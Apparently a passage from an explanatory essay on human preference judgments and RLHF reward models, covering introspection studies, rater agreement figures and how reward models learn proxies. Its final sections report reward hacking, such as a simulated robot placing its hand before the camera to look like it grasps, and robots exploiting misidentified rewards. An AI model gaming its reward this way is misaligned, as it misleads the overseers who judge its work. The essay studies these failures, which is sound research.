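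In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, they said things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, which nearly all of them could still remember.

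People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* and removed a description of a messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted the same effect.

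That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people infer a plausible cause for their judgment, much as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual cause. They will be right when the real cause is obvious. On this account, a musician who has always been told that timing makes music groove would give timing as the reason for their judgment, whether or not timing caused it.

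Nisbett and Wilson's work is open to several objections. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings were identical, so participants had no true answer to give about their quality. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study asked people about the causes of a decision, while introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair without knowing why it appealed to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't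 help anyone who collects raters' reasons to learn what caused their judgments.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

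In 2010 they repeated the trick in a supermarket with 180 shoppers, who tasted jams and smelled teas and noticed at most a third of the swaps. Other groups have also found choice blindness, though detection rates vary a lot between tasks. In the face experiment, people's explanations of real and swapped choices were so similar that a researcher reading them would have had trouble telling which were invented. This doesn't mean that people's explanations of their real choices are false.

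### When explaining changes the judgment

Asking people for reasons before they choose, rather than afterwards as in the examples so far, can change what they prefer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, there were five jams, and half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it, while the rest wrote about their choice of university major. Ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for the students who had not analysed the jams, and at only 0.11 for those who had.

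The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. A student who can describe a jam as chunky may start to care about chunkiness, even though it had little to do with how the jam tasted to her. In a second study with 243 students, Wilson and Schooler found that analysing their reasons also moved students' preferences for college courses away from expert opinion.

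The jam result deserves some caution. Most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have remembered the tastes poorly. According to The MIT Press Reader, five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five is too few to prove anything. A direct replication of the jam experiment is hard to find. The experts are also a debatable standard, because a student who disagrees with them is not wrong about what she likes. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided that problem by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later.

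A similar effect with faces has been replicated on a large scale. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robber. Of those who then described his face, 38% picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of those who did not. When more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, describing the face lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. In a version where people wrote the description straight after the video and saw the line-up later, the drop was about 4 points. Describing a face can therefore interfere with recognising it, but how much depends heavily on timing.

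Explaining a preference can distort it, but there is no good evidence that people judge better by not thinking. In a study that The MIT Press Reader describes, 60% of people distracted with anagrams picked the best of four fictional cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought the choice over. Supporters took this to mean that people make complex decisions better through unconscious thought than through conscious thought. Many researchers failed to replicate the result, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction.

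### What people can report accurately

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that psychologists had been too quick to dismiss verbal reports, because people can accurately report what they are currently attending to. People who think aloud during a task only have to voice what is already in mind, but if an experimenter later asks why they did something, they may have to guess. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, whereas asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change it.

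Most of the errors that Nisbett and Wilson reported came from asking people why after the fact, which is when Ericsson and Simon would expect errors, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. But thinking aloud would not have solved the jazz musicians' problem, because a listener can say "the piano is dragging" only if she notices the delay.

People can sometimes explain their choices well after making them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2023), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options with several attributes and then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted each person's choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times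 the chance rate. A sample of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

These participants had an advantage over someone judging groove, because the attributes were already separate and named. Someone choosing between two recordings has to identify the attributes before reporting how much each one mattered.

### What nobody has said yet

Experts who cannot explain a judgment may be relying on something that cannot be put into words, or on something simple that nobody has yet described. Chick sexing shows how easily people confuse the two. Hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, when they look almost identical. Professional sexers examine the bead, a tiny bump inside the chick's vent, and sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, notes that sexers often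 claim to have no idea how they decide.

*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) investigated what expert chick sexers were seeing. Biederman had studied a page of photographs on and off for almost twenty years without finding any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast in the bead, which bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females.

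They tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing. The participants sorted 18 photographs of chicks by sex; half the chicks were male. Some participants then spent about a minute reading a page of instructions on where to look and what shapes to look for. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a different order.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
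|---|---|---|
| Novices, with instruction | 60.5% (average of all novices) | 84% |
| Novices, without instruction | 59% | 54% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | (tested once) |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between the two groups' error rates rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This is better evidence than the scores are that the written rule captured much of what the professionals were doing.

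The novices had not become experts, though. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult chicks. When the results are weighted by how common each type is, the professionals' score rises to about 84%. That is still far below their accuracy on real birds, which they can squeeze gently to make an unclear bead easier to read. The professionals also said they had spent years learning rare types, which the simple rule may not cover. And opening the vent without hurting the chick takes dexterity that written instructions can't provide.

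In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was relational. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. The late downbeat in jazz may be similar, since researchers could state it in a sentence once they had measured it. An expert's failure to explain a judgment is therefore poor evidence that no explanation exists. That claim becomes plausible only after a serious search for an explanation has failed, and even then a later search might succeed.

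### Copying a judge without asking for reasons

It is possible to reproduce an expert's judgments without any explanation from the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used data from 29 clinicians who had judged, from personality test profiles, whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He modelled each clinician as a weighted sum of the 11 test scores in a profile:

$$\text{predicted judgment} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}$$

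Goldberg chose the weights to match the clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, the models predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they imitated, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28.

The copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A tired clinician may judge the same profile differently on Monday and Friday, but the formula always gives the same answer. If everything the formula misses is random error, then

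$$r(\text{judge, truth}) = r(\text{formula, truth}) \times r(\text{judge, formula})$$

If the judge's departures from the formula were only noise, a judge whose judgments correlated at 0.8 with the formula would be 80% as accurate as the formula. If the judge does better than this, the judge has some real insight that the formula misses, which could include tacit knowledge. When the formula is still more accurate overall, inconsistency has lowered the judge's accuracy more than the insight has raised it.

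Robyn Dawes found a similar pattern in 1971 in admissions to a psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with faculty's later ratings of the students. The predictions of a model of the committee, based on test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college, correlated with them at 0.25.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that these models did well mostly because they included the right variables and correctly treated each as a good or a bad sign, not because they had captured knowledge the experts couldn't state. They gave the variables random weights, keeping only the direction of each one correct. In the admissions data, the random models averaged 0.39, well above the model of the committee, and equal weights gave 0.48. Random weights also did about as well as the models of Goldberg's clinicians.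 Experts can often state both the relevant variables and their direction.

Goldberg and Dawes didn't need the judges' explanations, but they did need a list of measurable variables, and no adequate list exists for groove. A reward model can learn from the recordings themselves, so it doesn't need one. Goldberg and Dawes also had a diagnosis or a later rating to show when their model had improved on the judge. Groove has no such outside check because it depends on how listeners respond, so the closest thing to a check on one listener's judgment is the judgment of other listeners.

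## How far do raters agree, and what does agreement show?

Developers of reward models also check raters mainly against one another. They usually report an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters make the same choice. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

### Agreement in the early RLHF papers

The best-known agreement rates date from 2019 to 2022 and concern models that are long out of date. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the labelers they had hired only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

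In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labelers more closely, giving them feedback on practice comparisons, discussing hard cases in a chat room and dismissing the weakest. The labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73% (give or take 4 points) on one set of summaries. Their agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained model, and rose to about 80% when a person had written one of them.

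Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected judgments on a much wider range of tasks. The labelers who produced their training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so a higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean better raters.

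Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, because they thought human feedback was most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". The sense of groove in music would be a good example.

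### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that the raters share an ordering of the items, and that each rater's choice matches it with probability $p$, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both match the ordering or both miss it:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two raters agree 73% of the time, $p$ is about 0.84. A reward model that had learned the shared ordering perfectly would therefore predict a single rater's choices only 84% of the time, because the rater departs from that ordering the other 16% of the time. The maximum accuracy would be 72% with 60% agreement and 89% with 80% agreement.

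This calculation treats every comparison as equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of comparisons are obvious and the other 54% are coin flips. Raters would again agree 73% of the time (0.46 plus half of 0.54), but no model could predict more than 73% of their choices. The true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and $p$, depending on how difficulty varies across comparisons.

When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one labeler's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The formula would predict about 78% if all comparisons were equally hard, whereas voting would not have helped if the disagreements were all coin flips. This suggests that their summary comparisons were closer to the equally hard case.

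The formula also assumes that raters share one ordering and make mistakes independently. If their tastes differ, a model that is given the rater's identity can beat the ceiling. Any bias they share becomes part of the ordering, so $p$ measures how closely they follow the biased ordering.

Matching a typical rater is easier than reaching the ceiling, the standard set by an ideal model with none of a rater's noise. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both standards. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. The reward models were about as good as another labeler, but could have been as much as 11 points below the ceiling.

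A model can also agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well AI responses supported human agency. Agreement between each worker's scores and the average of the other workers' scores was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average was 0.58. The paper treats this as support for the quality of the model's judgments. But a model could agree more closely with the average just by being more consistent than a person, as Goldberg's models of clinicians were.

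### Experts and subjective tasks

Recent agreement rates come mostly from research data sets. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Even trained professionals can agree only weakly. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid ten graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience to compare posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. Five designers judged each set of images. Their rankings of overall preference had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the researchers' measures, the designers agreed about as much as people do about sushi or films, and less than people do about the quality of photo-style images. The shared signal in their judgments was roughly twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for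 colour harmony.

None of nine existing models matched the majority of the designers more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%. That is less than halfway from the 50% expected from guessing to the 74% that Zhu and colleagues give as the ceiling for a single rater, though they describe it as approaching the ceiling.

Even noisier judgments can still contain something shared. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a single rating of how safe a place looked had a reliability of 0.138, slightly below the correlation of about 0.18 between two students in Janata's groove study. When several ratings were averaged per image, the highest correlation a model could reach rose to 0.737. According to the paper, this ceiling applies to agreement with the people who gave the ratings, not with an ideal perceiver.

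### Why raters disagree

Inattention cannot explain much of the disagreement between raters. A rater who answers at random still agrees with another rater half the time, so for inattention alone to reduce agreement to 73%, raters would have to answer at random in about a third of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters do so in 10% of comparisons, which by itself would leave agreement at about 90%. Stiennon's researchers, who had good reason to pay attention, agreed no more often than their labelers did.

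The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of their disagreements must have arisen because one person noticed a detail the other missed, although people can also talk each other into agreeing.

Raters may also disagree because the options are almost equally good. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) examines how listeners compare computer-generated voices. In one data set, where many clips had audible faults, two random halves of the listeners reached the same majority verdict 81% of the time. In another, 15 people judged each pair of clips from four commercial systems, and the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. Overall, each system won between 49% and 51% of its votes.

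On the same commercial clips, the paper reports a ceiling of 76%, the share of individual listeners who sided with the majority. This is much higher than 53%, but it includes only pairs with a clear majority. If 15 listeners judged many pairs by flipping coins, some pairs would still get 11 or 12 votes for one side, and on those pairs 73% to 80% of listeners would agree with the majority. To avoid this mistake, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from half of the raters and tests models on the other half.

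Near ties probably become more common as models improve. The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on all their data correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for answers from their earliest models, 70% for better answers and 67% for the best. They took this as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart.

### Differences of taste

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. They kept creative and everyday questions that did not depend on technical accuracy, and dropped cases where the user thought both answers were bad. Users chose a winner 79% of the time and called the rest ties. Two other people checked 50 of the comparisons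 and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

Seven reward models predicted the users' choices between 60% and 69% of the time. The same models scored between 59% and 84% on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, so models that were much better at recognising correct answers were only slightly better at predicting choices on subjective questions.

Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest reasons why someone might prefer each answer. They sorted the reasons into two groups by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. The groups were almost unrelated to whether a reason favoured the winner or the loser (a score of 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, some users wanted long, detailed answers, while others wanted short ones. The researchers concluded that people have no unified preferences on subjective questions.

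That conclusion is too strong. A reward model can predict 69% of choices, so users must share some preferences. The sorting test is also weak, because an algorithm that divides reasons into two groups may divide them by topic rather than by whether people usually like what they describe. Each vote came from only one user, so we cannot tell whether a surprising choice came from unusual taste, a near tie or carelessness.

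The researchers also trained a model to choose between two answers when given a stated criterion, and its choices were correct about 97% of the time. But GPT-4o had written the criteria by looking at the same pairs of answers, so the result shows that the answers differed in ways people could describe, not that users chose for those reasons.

Some apparent differences of taste come from asking one question about several qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% when they judged helpfulness alone and 67% when they judged safety alone. Two people might agree about which answer is more helpful and which is safer, yet choose differently because they weigh the two qualities differently. Agreement also depends on which quality is judged. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

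### Judgments made up on the spot

A rater may also have no opinion until someone asks for one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists assumptions behind RLHF, including that human preferences exist and that researchers can measure them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should test these assumptions before deciding how to combine people's choices. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or gave different answers when the wording changed.

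Two existing data sets include cases where the same person rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people rated AI answers on a 100-point scale. For 20% of similar pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the figure was 36%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. The 56% figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. Either raters with many pairs were much more consistent than the median rater, or the median excludes raters who were never inconsistent.

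The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and another 32% as constructed preferences, which people form from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

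These percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, so they do not show how often raters lack a preference. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They call it telling that every inconsistency about greetings and similar exchanges was classified as a non-attitude, but they had classified the cases partly by type of content. A score on a 100-point scale may vary more than a choice between two answers, and the researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

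In the PluriHarms data, when the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people with different beliefs about what an AI agent could do also changed their preferences.

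Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency did not average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

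It is also unclear whether developers should remove these raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve theirs. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the raters were not simply careless, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Passing these checks rules out constant inattention, but not occasional lapses.

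### Agreement without perception

High agreement does not show that raters perceived the quality either. Raters who always chose the longer answer would agree 100% of the time without judging quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that, for summaries of news articles, picking the longer one matched a labeler's choice 62% of the time, nearly as often as two labelers matched each other (67%). For one set of Reddit summaries, the figures were 54% and 69%. Length is not purely a bias here, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

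Raters can also share a bias toward polished answers. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, presumably because the links looked helpful and few people clicked them. Lambert adds that the beginning of an answer can influence people's preferences too much. When raters share a bias, collecting more votes makes the result more reliable but does not reduce the bias.

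The same problem arises when the raters are AI models. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models compare 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six audio models received only the songs, and 28 versions of vision models received only the videos. Each model compared every pair of songs or videos by the same group in both orders, five times each, and the researchers turned the results into rankings.

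The models agreed much more about videos than about songs. For songs, the rankings of the two most similar audio models correlated at 0.53 on average, and the correlations for several pairs of models were close to zero or negative. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole set of rankings, ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos.

These ranges are not comparable as they stand, because W is higher by chance when there are fewer rankings. W would average about 0.17 for six random rankings and about 0.04 for 28. Converting W to the average correlation between two models gives ranges of −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, so the number of rankings alone does not explain the difference.

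The models' agreement about videos does not show that they perceive quality. Many of the 28 were different sizes or settings of the same few models, and models with similar training may share biases. Their video rankings correlated with early YouTube views for the three groups the researchers checked, but only one correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and views also depend on fame and marketing. The study had no human ratings for comparison. Low agreement about songs is equally hard to interpret, since the models might have different tastes or barely respond to musical quality.

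### Telling perception from bias and noise

Researchers can separate most of these explanations by combining three measurements. They can ask the same person to repeat a comparison, compare the choices of people who have never discussed the task, and check whether those people still agree on minimal pairs.

| What produces the choices | Same person, asked again | Two strangers | Two strangers, minimal pairs |
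|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perception of the quality | High agreement | High | High |
| Shared bias, such as a liking for length | High | High | Near chance |
| Stable differences of taste | High | Low | Low |
| Noise or judgments made up on the spot | Low | Low | Low |

Real data will mix these cases, so the comparisons between columns matter more than any single rate. Suppose strangers agree 73% of the time. If people also repeat their own choices only 73% of the time, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If they repeat 95% of their choices, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which may be differences in taste or in how they understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency.

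A rater asked the same question again after a minute may remember their first answer, while one asked after a year may have changed their mind. Varying the wording and the order of the options helps identify judgments made up on the spot, which are more likely to change when the wording or order does.

Minimal pairs are what separate perception from bias, and Stiennon and colleagues ran a test that comes close. They had labelers improve existing summaries, then asked other labelers to choose between the two versions without knowing which one was the edit. People preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% of the time when it was shorter. If they had been judging by length alone, they would have rejected the shorter ones, so they were also responding to something else. The gap between the two figures may reflect a liking for length, or the longer edits may have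 been bigger improvements. (Their larger reward model preferred the shorter edits only 66% of the time.)

Agreement on minimal pairs may be low because raters were relying on a feature that is the same in both items, or because the remaining difference is too small to perceive. Researchers can check whether it is too small by making it larger, as in the groove experiments, which doubled the timing deviations.

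Among the groove studies, the downbeat experiment gives the best evidence of a perception that people share but cannot explain, although the recordings it compared differed in more than the feature being tested.

Most preference data sets do not allow these comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of outputs, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used data sets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. A developer using such data can test a reward model on more choices of the same kind, but a high score will not show whether perception or bias produced those choices.

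## When does a preference learner pick up the quality, and when a proxy?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 choices, and no written definition of a good backflip, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backward rotation, with bonuses for height and other movements. The robot trained on the formula did flip, but it looked much less elegant. The comparison was informal and made by the people who had invented the method, but it helps explain the appeal of learning from choices.

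In an early failure from the same project, another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. Raters rewarded this because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

A reward model gives weight to whatever predicts the raters' choices. What predicted those choices was close to what people wanted for the backflip but not for the grasp.

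### Groove or genre?

Suppose listeners compare a soul song with a folk song in each pair and choose the song they think has more groove. Suppose also that the soul song has more groove in 90% of pairs, and that each choice matches the true order with probability 0.84, which is what 73% agreement between raters implies if all pairs are equally hard.

A model that measures groove perfectly will match 84% of the listeners' choices. A model that always picks the soul song will match

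$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.16 = 0.772$$

or about 77%. The second term covers the pairs in which the folk song grooves more, where the genre model matches a listener only if the listener makes a mistake.

The table also shows what happens with noisier listeners, whose choices match the true order 70% of the time.

| Pairs | Groove model (listeners at 0.84) | Genre model (listeners at 0.84) | Groove model (listeners at 0.70) | Genre model (listeners at 0.70) |
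|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 84% | 77% | 70% | 66% |
| Both songs from the same genre | 84% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Folk song has more groove | 84% | 16% | 70% | 30% |

If listeners are right with probability $p$ and genre points the same way as groove in a share $a$ of pairs, the gap between the two models on ordinary pairs is $(2p-1)(1-a)$. This gap is 7 points with the better listeners and 4 with the noisier ones. On pairs from a single genre, the gap is $p - 0.5$, five times as large in both cases.

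A developer who sees a score of 77% on ordinary pairs can't tell whether the model learned groove or a proxy, because a model that judged groove itself but got 10% of pairs wrong would also score 77%.

Reward models for text show a similar pattern. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether they score right answers above wrong ones, with each answer written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs, and the styles match in the normal pairs (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

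In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. It chose the right answer in 91.3% of easy pairs, 74.4% of normal pairs and 41.3% of hard pairs. A model that judged only by style would have scored 100%, 50% and 0%, while one that judged only by content would have scored about the same on all three. The trained model evidently used both. A version twice the size reached 49.8% on the hard pairs, no better than guessing. Both models are small, so these figures may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies use.

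### How fitting divides the weight

Why would a model give any weight to genre if listeners choose by groove? Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the two features:

$$r = w_{\text{groove}} \times \text{groove} + w_{\text{genre}} \times \text{genre}$$

For each pair, let $d$ be the winner's value on a feature minus the loser's, which in this example is +1 or −1. The training procedure changes the feature's weight by

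$$\Delta w = \eta \,(1 - P)\, d$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the listener's choice and $\eta$ is a small step size. A feature gains weight when the winner has more of it, and gains most when the model had considered that choice unlikely.

Both weights start at zero, so $P$ is 0.5 for every pair. Groove favours the winner in 84% of pairs and the loser in 16%, so its average difference is 0.68. Genre's average difference is 0.772 minus 0.228, or 0.544. So after the first step, genre has 80% as much weight as groove, although no listener chose by genre.

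Later steps correct this if the model can measure groove exactly. As the model becomes more confident, the pairs in which groove and genre conflict have more influence on the weights, and listeners prefer the one with more groove in 84% of those pairs. With enough data, the weight on genre returns to zero and the weight on groove settles at 1.66. But only one pair in ten has such a conflict, so a small data set may leave some weight on genre.

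The result is different if the model measures groove imperfectly. Suppose it orders only 80% of pairs correctly by groove but always classifies genre correctly. The best possible fit now gives genre a weight of 1.03 and groove only 0.50. The model will follow genre whenever genre and its groove reading conflict. That is the better choice, because the groove reading is wrong in 69% of those cases. The model will match 77% of ordinary choices and 70% of choices within a genre, but only 16% when the folk song grooves more. More data of the same kind won't help, since this is already the best fit.

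*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a proxy gains weight when scores are weighted sums. The proxy can differ on average between winners and losers, or it can vary together with the features that matter. In the ideal version of the groove example, these two effects cancel. Both depend on which items people compare, so collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove reliance on the proxy. The analysis covers direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to choices without a separate reward model, but the penalty has the same form.

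### Accurate predictions and useless robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how badly preference learning can fail on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. A formula, rather than people, supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward and could compare it with the learned one. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained a robot on its scores.

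| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Reward misidentification occurs when a reward model predicts preferences accurately but leads to poor behaviour when a system trains on it. A related problem, causal confusion, occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the cause of a preference instead of on the cause itself.

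The reaching robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training clips, and no clip showed a robot spinning that fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from the front, so "further back" predicted preferences as well as "closer to the mouth" did.

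Both failures came from behaviour that the training comparisons hardly covered. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies.

### Four conditions for learning the quality

A preference learner has a good chance of learning the quality itself if the input preserves the quality, the training items vary in it, the labels carry enough signal, and nothing easier to detect varies with it.

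**The input preserves the quality.** In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues left the pieces of food out of the reward model's input. The robot trained on its scores brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model's input included the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it.

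A reward model may not learn a quality well even when its input contains the necessary information. In the scratching task, the reward model received all the raw measurements that define a scratch, but it learned the task well only after the researchers added a single feature recording whether a scratch had happened. A reward model for groove would need audio detailed enough to preserve a 30-millisecond delay, in a form that makes the delay easy to use.

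**The items vary in the quality.** This variation helps most when it is independent of variation in other things. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) took AI answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences from a formula that weighted instruction-following three times as heavily as truthfulness, and varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training data.

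When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was right on 69.3% of similar new pairs and 64.5% of pairs in which the scores tended to point in opposite directions. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. The gap doubled from about 5 points to 10, but a developer who tested only on similar pairs would have seen a drop of less than 2 points. The correlation in the full data set was 0.63, so the problem is realistic. Both features were real parts of the preference, so a model can weigh them wrongly even when neither is an irrelevant proxy.

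It also matters which raters judge which items. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of raters. One group cared about helpfulness and rated only requests for assistance, while the other cared about harmlessness and rated only harmful requests. None of three types of reward model reached 55% accuracy in predicting how one group would judge the other group's requests. A groove data set would have the same weakness if jazz fans rated only jazz and metal fans rated only metal.

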